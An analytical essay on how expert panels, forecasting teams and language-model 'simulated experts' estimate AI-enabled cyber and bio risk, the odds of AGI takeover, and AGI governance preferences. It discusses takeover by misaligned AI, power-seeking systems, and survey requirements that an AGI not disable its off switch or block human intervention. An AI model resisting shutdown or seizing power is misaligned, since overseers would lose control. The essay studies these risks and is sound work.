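SaferAI first tried the method on a single step of a cyberattack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* describes an online workshop where experts estimated the chance that a criminal gang, having completed the earlier steps, produces and deploys working malware. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25 per cent without AI. The experts saw five Cybench tasks, the easiest of which had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes and the hardest five and a half hours.

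SaferAI invited 20 people, and seven gave estimates for all five tasks. It dropped two of those seven because they had misunderstood the question. The two-hour workshop allowed 15 minutes per task, with seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

The experts thought the AI models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent. A model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. The second range is wide mainly because SaferAI had split the experts into two groups, which disagreed. Group A thought that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that competition exercises were too tidy to resemble real criminal work, and that few people know how to use such a model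 well.

SaferAI published the individual answers, so one can see what the discussion did. These are the estimates for the fourth task, from the five experts who remained:

| Group | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% |
| A | 40% | 55% |
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 35% | 33% |
| B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the group averages from 18 percentage points to 25. If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have seen near-agreement and could have wrongly concluded that the experts knew the answer. The average of all five final estimates, 48 per cent, is at least 7 points away from every individual estimate.

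The discussion also seems to have corrected errors. One expert put the chance at 75 per cent with a model that could solve only the easiest task, then lowered it to 30 after talking to the others. But some experts still felt drawn to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Several asked how well the victim was defended and how much time the gang had. Experts also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task every time or only once.

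SaferAI concluded that more benchmarks of this kind would not settle the disagreement, because the groups disagreed about what the scores mean. It recommended uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

The full study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, followed in December 2025. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which an organised gang holds a small company's data to ransom. The experts estimated each of the model's ten factors at five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason. The experts worked alone over several weeks, and superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds. To limit the work, SaferAI left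 out any step that attackers already complete at least 85 per cent of the time without AI.

The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder. SaferAI suggests that this partly reflects real doubt about very capable models, but it may also arise because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of gangs has no such limit. When SaferAI combined the estimates, the mean increase in total risk lay above the interquartile range, so more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean. A small share of very high values therefore accounted for much of the mean.

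SaferAI also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08, almost no relation, to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. They measure consistency, not accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

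Two answers looked like careless mistakes. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same figure for all five capability levels. Some carelessness is unsurprising with 50 estimates to make.

SaferAI estimated that the best AI models of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The human panel had worked on only one scenario. For the nine-scenario comparison, SaferAI used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model prompted to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values. The largest increase was in the scenario where amateurs send deceptive emails. Across the scenarios, SaferAI found no consistent pattern in which kind of attacker gained most or which of the four factors mattered most.

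In the other two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One reason is that the simulated experts expected current AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. Another is an artefact of the curves. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline is the earlier curve for the number of gangs, which has a peak of 20 and a mean of 35. If a simulated expert thinks AI will attract slightly more gangs and gives a curve that peaks at 22 and runs from 15 to 40, the mean is (15 + 4 × 22 + 40) / 6, or about 24, and the estimated risk falls by almost a third. The same effect could hide part of the increase in the other seven scenarios. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

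### Language models posing as experts

Simulated experts are attractive because real ones are scarce and slow, but their accuracy is hard to establish. SaferAI began by comparing the simulated experts' answers with the human panel's on the small-company scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70 per cent, and the difference in the overall increase in risk sometimes exceeded a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a harder task a lower estimate than an easier one, which makes no sense because the prompt specified that the criminals' model could solve all the easier tasks too.

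Lorenz and Fritz (2026), of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested the idea more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's study. The two researchers ran a complete Delphi with language models as the panellists and as the mediator that summarises each round. Since nobody knows the true answers to the risk questions, they looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass.

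In the first test, the panels predicted one AI system's hidden score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the other systems' scores. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. In the second test, the panels made predictions without knowing the names of the systems or benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks, their predictions no longer had any useful relation to the true scores, which suggests that the panels had been using the names. The panels' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

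Both tests are about predicting benchmark scores, which researchers can already measure. The only check on the step from a score to real harm is the comparison with human panels. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points away from Group A's, while the two human groups were nearly 17 points apart. GPT-5.1 therefore reproduced one group's opinion well, but nobody knows which group was right. Agreement with Group A is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, because language models learn from much the same reports that security experts read.

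The December scenario produced a larger disagreement. The table shows the median final estimates for a gang with a model that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The last row multiplies the two medians, which gives only a rough idea of each panel's view of the total:

| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
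| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's estimates imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. Lorenz and Fritz found the same limits on criminals, such as police action and a crowded market, in both models' written reasons, so the reasons don't explain the gap. SaferAI's simulated experts, which ran on a different Claude model, had given lower estimates than the human panel. Applying a correction for one model's bias to another model could therefore make the second model's bias worse.

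Having one model play several specialists does little to create a varied panel. In the first round, different specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between specialists shrank to 0.5 points, and the gap between models barely changed.

The simulated panels did expose a badly worded question. The briefing for one item gave the average ransom paid, $550,000, and the share of victims who pay, 30 per cent. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, while the human experts had used $550,000. On the Opus 4.1 panel, the one simulated expert who had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was far above the others'. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question,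 GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. However, Lorenz and Fritz knew which question to check because they had human answers for comparison. An organiser who used only language models would have had no reason to suspect that the panel was converging on the wrong reading.

Rerunning the December study with GPT-5.1 cost about 11 dollars and took 11 minutes, while human experts had needed weeks. At that price, organisers could use simulated panels to test questions before giving them to people, and to repeat a study when new evidence appears. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 elicitation on melting ice sheets this way, and adding later observations lowered the estimated rise in sea level by 11 to 28 per cent.

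### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. It asked them to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose, without breaking it into steps. It also asked how that chance would change if AI models passed certain tests.

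The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. This fell to 0.4 per cent if, in the same scenario, AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' safety restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

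Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken at face value, the panel's figures then imply a risk of 1.5 per cent, a fivefold increase. But people who think an ability is years away may treat its early arrival as a sign that AI is advancing quickly in general. Part of the increase may reflect that inference rather than the virology result.

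A later study let forecasters compare their expectations with an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks, with either the internet alone or the internet plus the language models of mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

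| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Almost all the forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do. The median forecaster expected AI to more than double their success rate, but it made no detectable difference. If the two groups were about the same size, roughly five people succeeded in one and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest effect. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their skills are to learn, though Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy.

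These panels expected AI to pass a written test later than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help people in the lab. Both errors would lead a panel to overestimate how steeply harm rises with benchmark scores, because AI reaches high scores before it gives the practical help. The experiment tested only novices and mid-2025 models, so it doesn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist.

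Forecasters changed their estimates only a little when they learned the result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Even the initial 0.3 per cent was well below the 1.5 per cent that the earlier panel had forecast if AI matched the virologists, which it had already done. The comparison is loose, because the later survey had different participants and also counted outbreaks causing a trillion dollars of damage. Still, people evidently didn't raise their estimates as the earlier panel's figures implied they should.

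Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the result of a future trial would change their estimates. If a repeat with newer models found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median estimated probability of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7 per cent. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be lower than 25 per cent, with a median prediction of 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

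## Catastrophe forecasts by teams of elite forecasters

The superforecasters predicted the result of Active Site's laboratory trial much more accurately than the virologists did. Results like this are a reason to ask skilled forecasters, as well as specialists, how likely an AI catastrophe is. Several small organisations now do so, choosing forecasters by their scores on past questions, few of which were about AI.

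### How a team arrives at a figure

Typically each member researches the question alone and writes down a probability with reasons. The members then read and challenge each other's reasoning and revise their estimates. An organiser combines the final estimates using a median, a mean or a geometric mean of odds, sometimes after dropping the most extreme ones (called trimming).

These teams' method is close to the IDEA protocol, but the members often know each other and may work together for years. They get used to arguing with each other, and they lack the anonymity that stops a confident talker from swaying a Delphi panel.

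### Samotsvety's forecasts of 2022

Eli Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere started Samotsvety as a team on a forecasting site, then invited people with strong records, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open. Some members joined through social connections, which Lifland says tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in that movement worry about AI.

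The group spent a few weekly meetings on Carlsmith's report about power-seeking AI. Most members had read it, though some only skimmed it or watched a presentation, and about five had some expertise in AI. Lifland then sent out a survey. Three of its five questions came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Samotsvety (2022) published these answers:

| Question | All 11 forecasters | The 5 not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Range |
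|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The takeover and transformative AI questions were conditional on no other catastrophe coming first. The FTX Foundation defined AGI as AI that changes the world about as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would.

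The 38 per cent is the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. The survey did not ask for the chance of AGI by 2070, but it should lie between the 20-year figure and the 2100 figure. Multiplying 38 per cent by each of these figures gives a chance of roughly 12 to 28 per cent that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe.

Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Restoring the dropped answers from the published ranges raises the takeover figure from 25 to about 27 per cent and the conditional figure from 38 to about 42 per cent, so trimming mattered little. The spread of answers matters far more, since forecasters who had discussed the same report for weeks still ranged from 3 to 91.5 per cent. The group published no reasons because its members lacked the time, so outsiders cannot see why they disagreed.

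Lifland ranked the group's forecasts below those of individuals with good judgment who had spent a lot of time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith. He ranked the group's forecasts above those of superforecasters in general, but admitted he was biased on that point.

### The 2023 update

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked Samotsvety to update its AGI timeline for a review of such forecasts, and later rated the result the best of the judgment-based forecasts it had reviewed. For the update, Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI differently, as an AI that can pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify it. The AI competes against people in the top 5 per cent for general knowledge, who can consult experts, and passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of those people. Samotsvety's members knew that a very capable AI might still fail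 this test, and agreed to follow the spirit of the definition.

Eight members gave forecasts. On average they put the chance of AGI at 31 per cent by 2030, 63 per cent by 2050 and 81 per cent by 2100. They agreed quite closely about 2030, with answers from 20 to 40 per cent.

The average date for an even chance of AGI was 2041, made later by two late answers; the median was 2038. The average date for a 90 per cent chance, 2164, leaves out two members who never reached 90 per cent because they thought some other disaster might prevent AGI. Müller and Bostrom's averages had the same flaw. The group's 95 per cent interval for the 90 per cent date begins in 2008, fifteen years before the forecast, because the method assumes a symmetrical spread around the average.

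Four months earlier, the group had put only a 32 per cent chance on AGI by late 2042. Samotsvety attributed the rise to further thought, time spent with the newest AI systems, and a shift from general statistical rules to considering how progress might go year by year. The change of definition probably contributed too, because an AI could pass for a person well before it transforms the economy. The members also thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20 per cent more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, though they were very unsure of this.

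### Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, ran a larger exercise on Carlsmith's six premises. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for it with a contract of $231,000. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report separately, ten of them with expertise in AI. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other's views, and more superforecasters joined. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round of updates. The table gives the median answers:

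| Premise | Carlsmith | Working alone, 2022 | Team, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
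| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The team's probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42 per cent, against Carlsmith's 21, but its probabilities for the last three multiply to only half of one per cent, against his 25. The superforecasters evidently expect people to contain a failure before it spreads. They also doubt that a permanent loss of power would always destroy humanity's potential. Whether it would is partly a question of values, on which a forecasting record gives no special authority.

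Between the two rounds, the risk implied by the premises fell while the stated risk tripled (last two rows). Some mismatch is expected, because the medians for the premises don't have to multiply to the median for the total, and the team had gained members. But individual answers show a mismatch too. One reviewer in 2022 put the total at 15 per cent, although that person's six premises multiply to 0.4 per cent.

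Good Judgment also asked about the outcome more directly. The team put a 40 per cent chance on AGI by 2070 and, if AGI did arrive by 2070, a 6 per cent chance on extinction or a drastic loss of potential by 2200 through loss of control. Together these give 2.4 per cent. The team's answers therefore support 0.2, 1 or 2.4 per cent, depending on how the estimate is calculated. The later deadline explains some of the difference, though probably not all of it. Lifland had argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's step-by-step layout biases people towards low estimates, and the team's answers are consistent with that.

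Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone on long-range questions, where superforecasters have a less proven record.

Set beside Samotsvety's survey, the Good Judgment figures differ most on the danger:

| Question | Samotsvety, 2022 | Good Judgment team, 2023 |
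|---|---|---|
| AGI within about 20 years | 32% | 12% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 60% |
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 6% |

The wording differs between the two exercises, and Samotsvety's last question covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI. But a sixfold gap is hard to explain by wording alone.

### Sentinel and the Swift Centre

Sempere now leads foresight at Sentinel, a team that watches for signs of large-scale catastrophe. Each week it collects millions of news items, uses language models to pick out the important ones, and has its forecasters discuss them and assign probabilities. The newsletter was still running in April 2026. Sentinel's method suits events that might come before a disaster, such as an outbreak or a military escalation, because people can check those forecasts within months.

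The Swift Centre, a British organisation, sells forecasts to companies and governments. According to Longterm Wiki's machine-written page *Swift Centre*, the organisation predicted how future AI systems would perform on capability tests for a Google DeepMind paper.

In early 2026 it made forecasts on five AI topics for the next 18 to 24 months: how autonomously AI agents can work, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible crash in the AI market, weapons that fire without human approval, and biological threats that involve language models. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a competition based on these forecasts, in which participants wrote 29 pieces of advice for political leaders. All the questions should be settled by early 2028.

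### Does a short-range record carry over?

Samotsvety warned that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that settle within twelve months. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that recommends work on AI risk, raises the same problem for superforecasters, who were selected for predicting near-term events and whose skill may not extend to distant and radically new ones. Forecasters who estimate the chance of a war this year soon get feedback on their estimates, but they get none on forecasts of an AI takeover.

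Some of the skill could still carry over to questions about AI, because a good record suggests that a person weighs evidence evenly, notices ambiguous wording and isn't swayed by a good story. Lifland defended the forecasts largely by comparing them with other sources. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because most don't see long-range forecasting as their job, and little to the forecasting site Metaculus because he guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. A reader commenting on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* added that Lifland alone was about as accurate on Metaculus as its whole community, so the group should do better. That is a fair reason to trust the group on Metaculus questions.

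The gap between Samotsvety and Good Judgment's team is stronger evidence against relying on forecasters' track records. Both groups chose people for their accuracy, and both read Carlsmith's report, yet one put the chance of catastrophe after AGI at 38 per cent and the other at 6 per cent. At least one of them is badly wrong, and their scores on past questions don't show which. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps how much each person already worried about AI.

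The breakdown of Samotsvety's forecasts by members' background supports this. Members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism gave much lower figures for catastrophe. Their figure for AGI was somewhat lower than the whole group's over 20 years (26 per cent against 32) and slightly higher by 2100. Ties to effective altruism therefore seem to go with expecting AGI a little sooner, and more strongly with worry about its effects. This subgroup had only five people, too few to be sure, and its 23 per cent for catastrophe after AGI is still almost four times the Good Judgment team's figure.

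The organisations also share members. Reletter's *Sentinel minutes* profile lists one writer, Vidur Kapur, who forecasts for Good Judgment, Sentinel, the Swift Centre and Samotsvety. If two of these groups published similar figures, readers should not count them as two independent opinions.

### Forecasts that have come due

Hardly any of the teams' AI forecasts have been settled. Six of Samotsvety's eight forecasters named 2025 or 2026 as the year by which AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving. By the end of 2025, no AI had been recognised as passing their test for AGI, which is the likely outcome if the chance was 10 per cent.

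Longterm Wiki gives the Swift Centre a Brier score of 0.115 on 13 public forecasts settled in 2025. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. Whether 0.115 is good depends on how hard the questions were. Someone who said 10 per cent to all 13 would score 0.07 if one of the events happened and 0.13 if two did. The questions the wiki names were about war, bird flu, oil and gas, so the score is weak evidence of the Centre's skill at forecasting AI.

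One-year forecasts about AI can be scored, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did this with a survey that anyone could answer. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, the hacking benchmark that SaferAI used. Some did not extend the existing trend, and others expected companies to hide high scores. On a software-engineering benchmark, they guessed 88 per cent, but the best result was 81. Elite teams might have done better, but these errors concern how AI companies behave and how benchmarks improve, which a record of forecasting geopolitics does not test.

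In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, two years sooner than the median expert. Superforecasters are therefore not always more cautious than experts. Lifland now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, which in 2026 estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI ones. Within three months, his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Neither forecast has resolved yet, but such large revisions show how unstable these dates are.

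Even after a question resolves, the result may reveal little about which forecasters were more accurate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters gave about a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares this with Samotsvety's forecast of 31 per cent. The definitions differ, but if they matched, the arrival of AGI by 2030 would favour Samotsvety by 31 to 1, while its absence would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 69, or about 1.4 to 1. Catastrophe forecasts have the same imbalance, and the outcome that would best distinguish the forecasters might leave nobody to score them.

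Scoring the teams on nearer AI questions would build a more relevant record, but it might not reduce the disagreement between worried and sceptical forecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found that progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes between them. The worried group cared most about research into making AI safe, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The two groups' estimates of AI risk were closer over longer time horizons, so they disagree partly about when the danger would come.

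## The Real-Time Delphi on governing artificial general intelligence

In 2023 the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington that studies the future, invited anyone working on the subject to say how the world should govern AGI. Forecasting teams, by contrast, are small and choose members who have predicted events accurately. Events can eventually prove a forecast wrong, but not an opinion about what the rules should be. The weight the results deserve therefore depends on who answered and what answers the questions allowed.

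The Millennium Project was founded in 1996 as a result of a study funded by UN bodies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. It now has 72 "Nodes", groups of local institutions and futures researchers that find participants, translate questionnaires and hold workshops. One of its founders, Theodore Gordon, wrote up RAND's 1964 forecasting study with Olaf Helmer and later developed the Real-Time Delphi, an online Delphi without separate rounds. The project's AGI study collected opinions in Phase 1 and ratings of proposals in Phase 2, and used both to develop a set of scenarios reaching to 2035.

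### Twenty-two questions to 55 people

The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) sets out 22 questions and the replies of 55 "AGI experts and thought leaders". The questions cover how AGI might arise, what values it should have, and how people could govern and control it. The project defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously, solving new problems at least as well as people. An AI that edits its own code is harder to supervise, so the definition probably made strict rules look more attractive.

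The 55 include Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, as well as six people whom the report identifies only by institution. Not all of them spoke to the project. In slides for its planning committee, the Millennium Project (2023) said it had interviewed about 25 and "documented another 30". Altman's replies, for example, come from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. Yet the Millennium Project (2026) announced the finished study with a description of this part as drawn from interviews with all 55. Published statements are usually made in response to other questions, so the organisers have to decide where they fit, without being able to ask what the person meant as they could in an interview. One reply about preventing an arms race comes from ChatGPT, which is not on the list of 55.

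Respondents disagreed about whether governments can control AGI at all. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, expected countries to sign treaties "and just not obey them". An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Sciences thought no treaty could stop a race between countries. A retired specialist on existential risk at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wanted monitoring so reliable that nobody could cheat, and said a pause of 10 to 20 years might become necessary if nobody could guarantee safety. Phase 1 was meant to supply material for a questionnaire and had no second round in which respondents could answer each other.

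### What a participant saw and could change

The questionnaire was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), the public invitation, and the project's general account of the method show how it worked for a participant:

1. They entered an email address and an access code printed in the invitation, then answered a few questions about themselves.
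2. They answered whichever questions they felt comfortable with. Six lists held 41 possible requirements for AGI and its governance, which participants scored on a scale with 10 at the top. Participants also rated five models of global governance from "very high" to "very low" for effectiveness, and could describe a model of their own.
3. They could explain any answer in a comment. The project attached no names to answers unless people signed their comments, though it published a list of participants.
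4. On each visit they saw their own answers beside the group's results so far, and could read other people's comments.
5. They could come back and change their answers as often as they liked until the deadline.

RAND's panels in 1964 waited about two months between questionnaires. Gordon and Pease introduced the "round-less" Real-Time Delphi as a way to shorten such studies, and tried it on a question about preventing terrorist attacks by a single deranged person.

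The first round of a conventional Delphi records what people think before they know what anyone else thinks, and a Real-Time Delphi largely gives this up to save time. According to *Real-Time Delphi*, by the German research institute IZT, everyone can read the others' assessments from the beginning. Only the earliest participants answer without seeing much. Steiner (2026), in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, adds that people respond to different information depending on when they join. Someone who signed in on 16 November saw a handful of answers, and someone who signed in on 30 December saw perhaps two hundred. If the first few were enthusiastic, later participants may have drifted towards them.

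As a remedy, Steiner, who helped develop a platform of this kind, proposes hiding the group's results until a set number of people have answered. The Millennium Project's report on Phase 2 mentions no such stage. Some evidence suggests that the problem is small in practice. Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011) compared data from conventional and real-time studies, looking separately at the effects of starting conditions, feedback and repetition, and found no significant difference in the final results.

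A bigger concern is that the feedback may have reached few people. Anyone who answered once and never returned was in effect taking a one-time survey that displayed other people's answers. The Phase 2 report doesn't state how many participants returned or how many changed a rating. Some clearly read each other's comments. When one wrote that a superintelligence might emerge in stealth, another replied that this was exactly why the world needed early warning signs.

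### How many people answered

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 gave at least one answer. It gives the number who answered nothing as 113, but 338 minus 229 is 109. *Future AI* (2026), on the Millennium Project's website, describes a survey of 335 people from 65 countries without mentioning that about a third of them answered nothing. The project's overview gives 229 experts from 47 countries, presumably counting only the countries of people who answered.

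These discrepancies are minor, but the total of 2,109 answers, which includes both scores and written comments, is harder to interpret. The five governance models received 920 ratings, leaving 1,189 answers for everything else. If the project counted each score separately, the 41 requirements had at most 29 scores each on average. If it counted each list as a single answer, the six lists and the open question had about 170 answers each, close to the 179 to 190 people who rated each model. The second reading is more likely, but the report gives only percentages for the requirements, so readers can't tell how many people scored each one.

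### Off switches and other requirements

For each requirement, the report gives the share of respondents who scored it 9 or 10. An off switch that people can use, and that also works automatically when an AGI breaks its operating rules, tops the first list with 70 per cent. Three requirements in later lists did better. The table shows the five highest-rated requirements and the four lowest:

| Requirement | Scored 9 or 10 |
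|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its human-controlled off switch or another AGI's, or prevent people from intervening | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI | 73% |
| People can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, and it also turns off automatically | 70% |
| No subliminal or psychological techniques to manipulate people | 68% |
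| Users keep a log of what the AGI does, like a flight recorder | 33% |
| Software inside every AGI allows national authorities to audit it continuously | 29% |
| An AGI has a rich capacity for self-reflection and compassion | 29% |
| The UN agency learns from the way treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons check compliance | 28% |

Participants preferred simple limits on what an AGI may do to elaborate monitoring systems. One commenter scored a list of rules highly because they found the rules clear, and more realistic because the limits were built into the AGI itself.

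Small differences between percentages mean little, because nearly identical requirements in the questionnaire sometimes got different results. The requirement that an AGI identify itself as AI got 74 per cent in one list, while the requirement that its output carry a label got 60 per cent in another. The percentages also count only scores of 9 and 10, so they don't show whether the remaining respondents scored a requirement 8 or zero.

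Participants also used the scores differently. One liked the idea of UN governance software but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Another gave a 7 to an AGI that knows how people should act, doubting that this was realistic but wanting the world to strive for it. The second participant also gave a 10 to monitoring for superintelligence, mostly because a high score would make discussion of it more likely. Scoring each requirement separately for desirability and feasibility would have avoided some of this inconsistency.

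### Five models of global governance

The five models drew much less enthusiasm than the off switch:

| Model | People who rated it | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others (a "TransInstitution"), assisted by narrow AI systems that monitor AGI | 179 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with existing UN and trade bodies | 184 | 46% | 29% | 24% |
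| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns, emerging from many developers | 187 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 180 | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 41% | 33% | 26% |

The percentages in the table come from the vote counts. The report itself gives 51 per cent for the first model and 47 for the second, because those figures are sums of rounded percentages.

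It then lists the models in order, but a few different answers would have changed that order. If eight of the first model's 90 supporters had chosen "50/50" instead, it would have come second, and three such changes would have put the second model behind the third. Even if the participants had been a random sample, each figure would have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, and only nine points separate the first model from the last. Participants could also skip questions, so somewhat different groups rated each model.

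The top-ranked model's lead is a little more secure than the gaps suggest, because it also had the fewest low ratings. But only half its raters thought it would be highly effective, and with one fewer high rating its median would have been "50/50", like those of the other four. Raters were most divided on the chip treaty, which the project credits to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. 42 per cent rated it high and 36 per cent low, a split that an average would have hidden by making them look undecided.

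The organisers also chose which governance models to compare. The Phase 1 report lists seven, drawn from a paper that Jerome Glenn, the project's chief executive, had written for the European Commission. The report's notes describe the TransInstitution as possibly the most effective, though the hardest to establish. They describe an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as easy to understand but probably too static. Phase 2 participants could read these assessments because their invitation linked to the report. Phase 2 compared five models, leaving out the one based on the nuclear agency, and the TransInstitution, the organisers' favourite, won. When asked for their own models, one participant proposed something like the nuclear agency, and others suggested copying the licensing of aircraft or medicines.

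### What the questions took for granted

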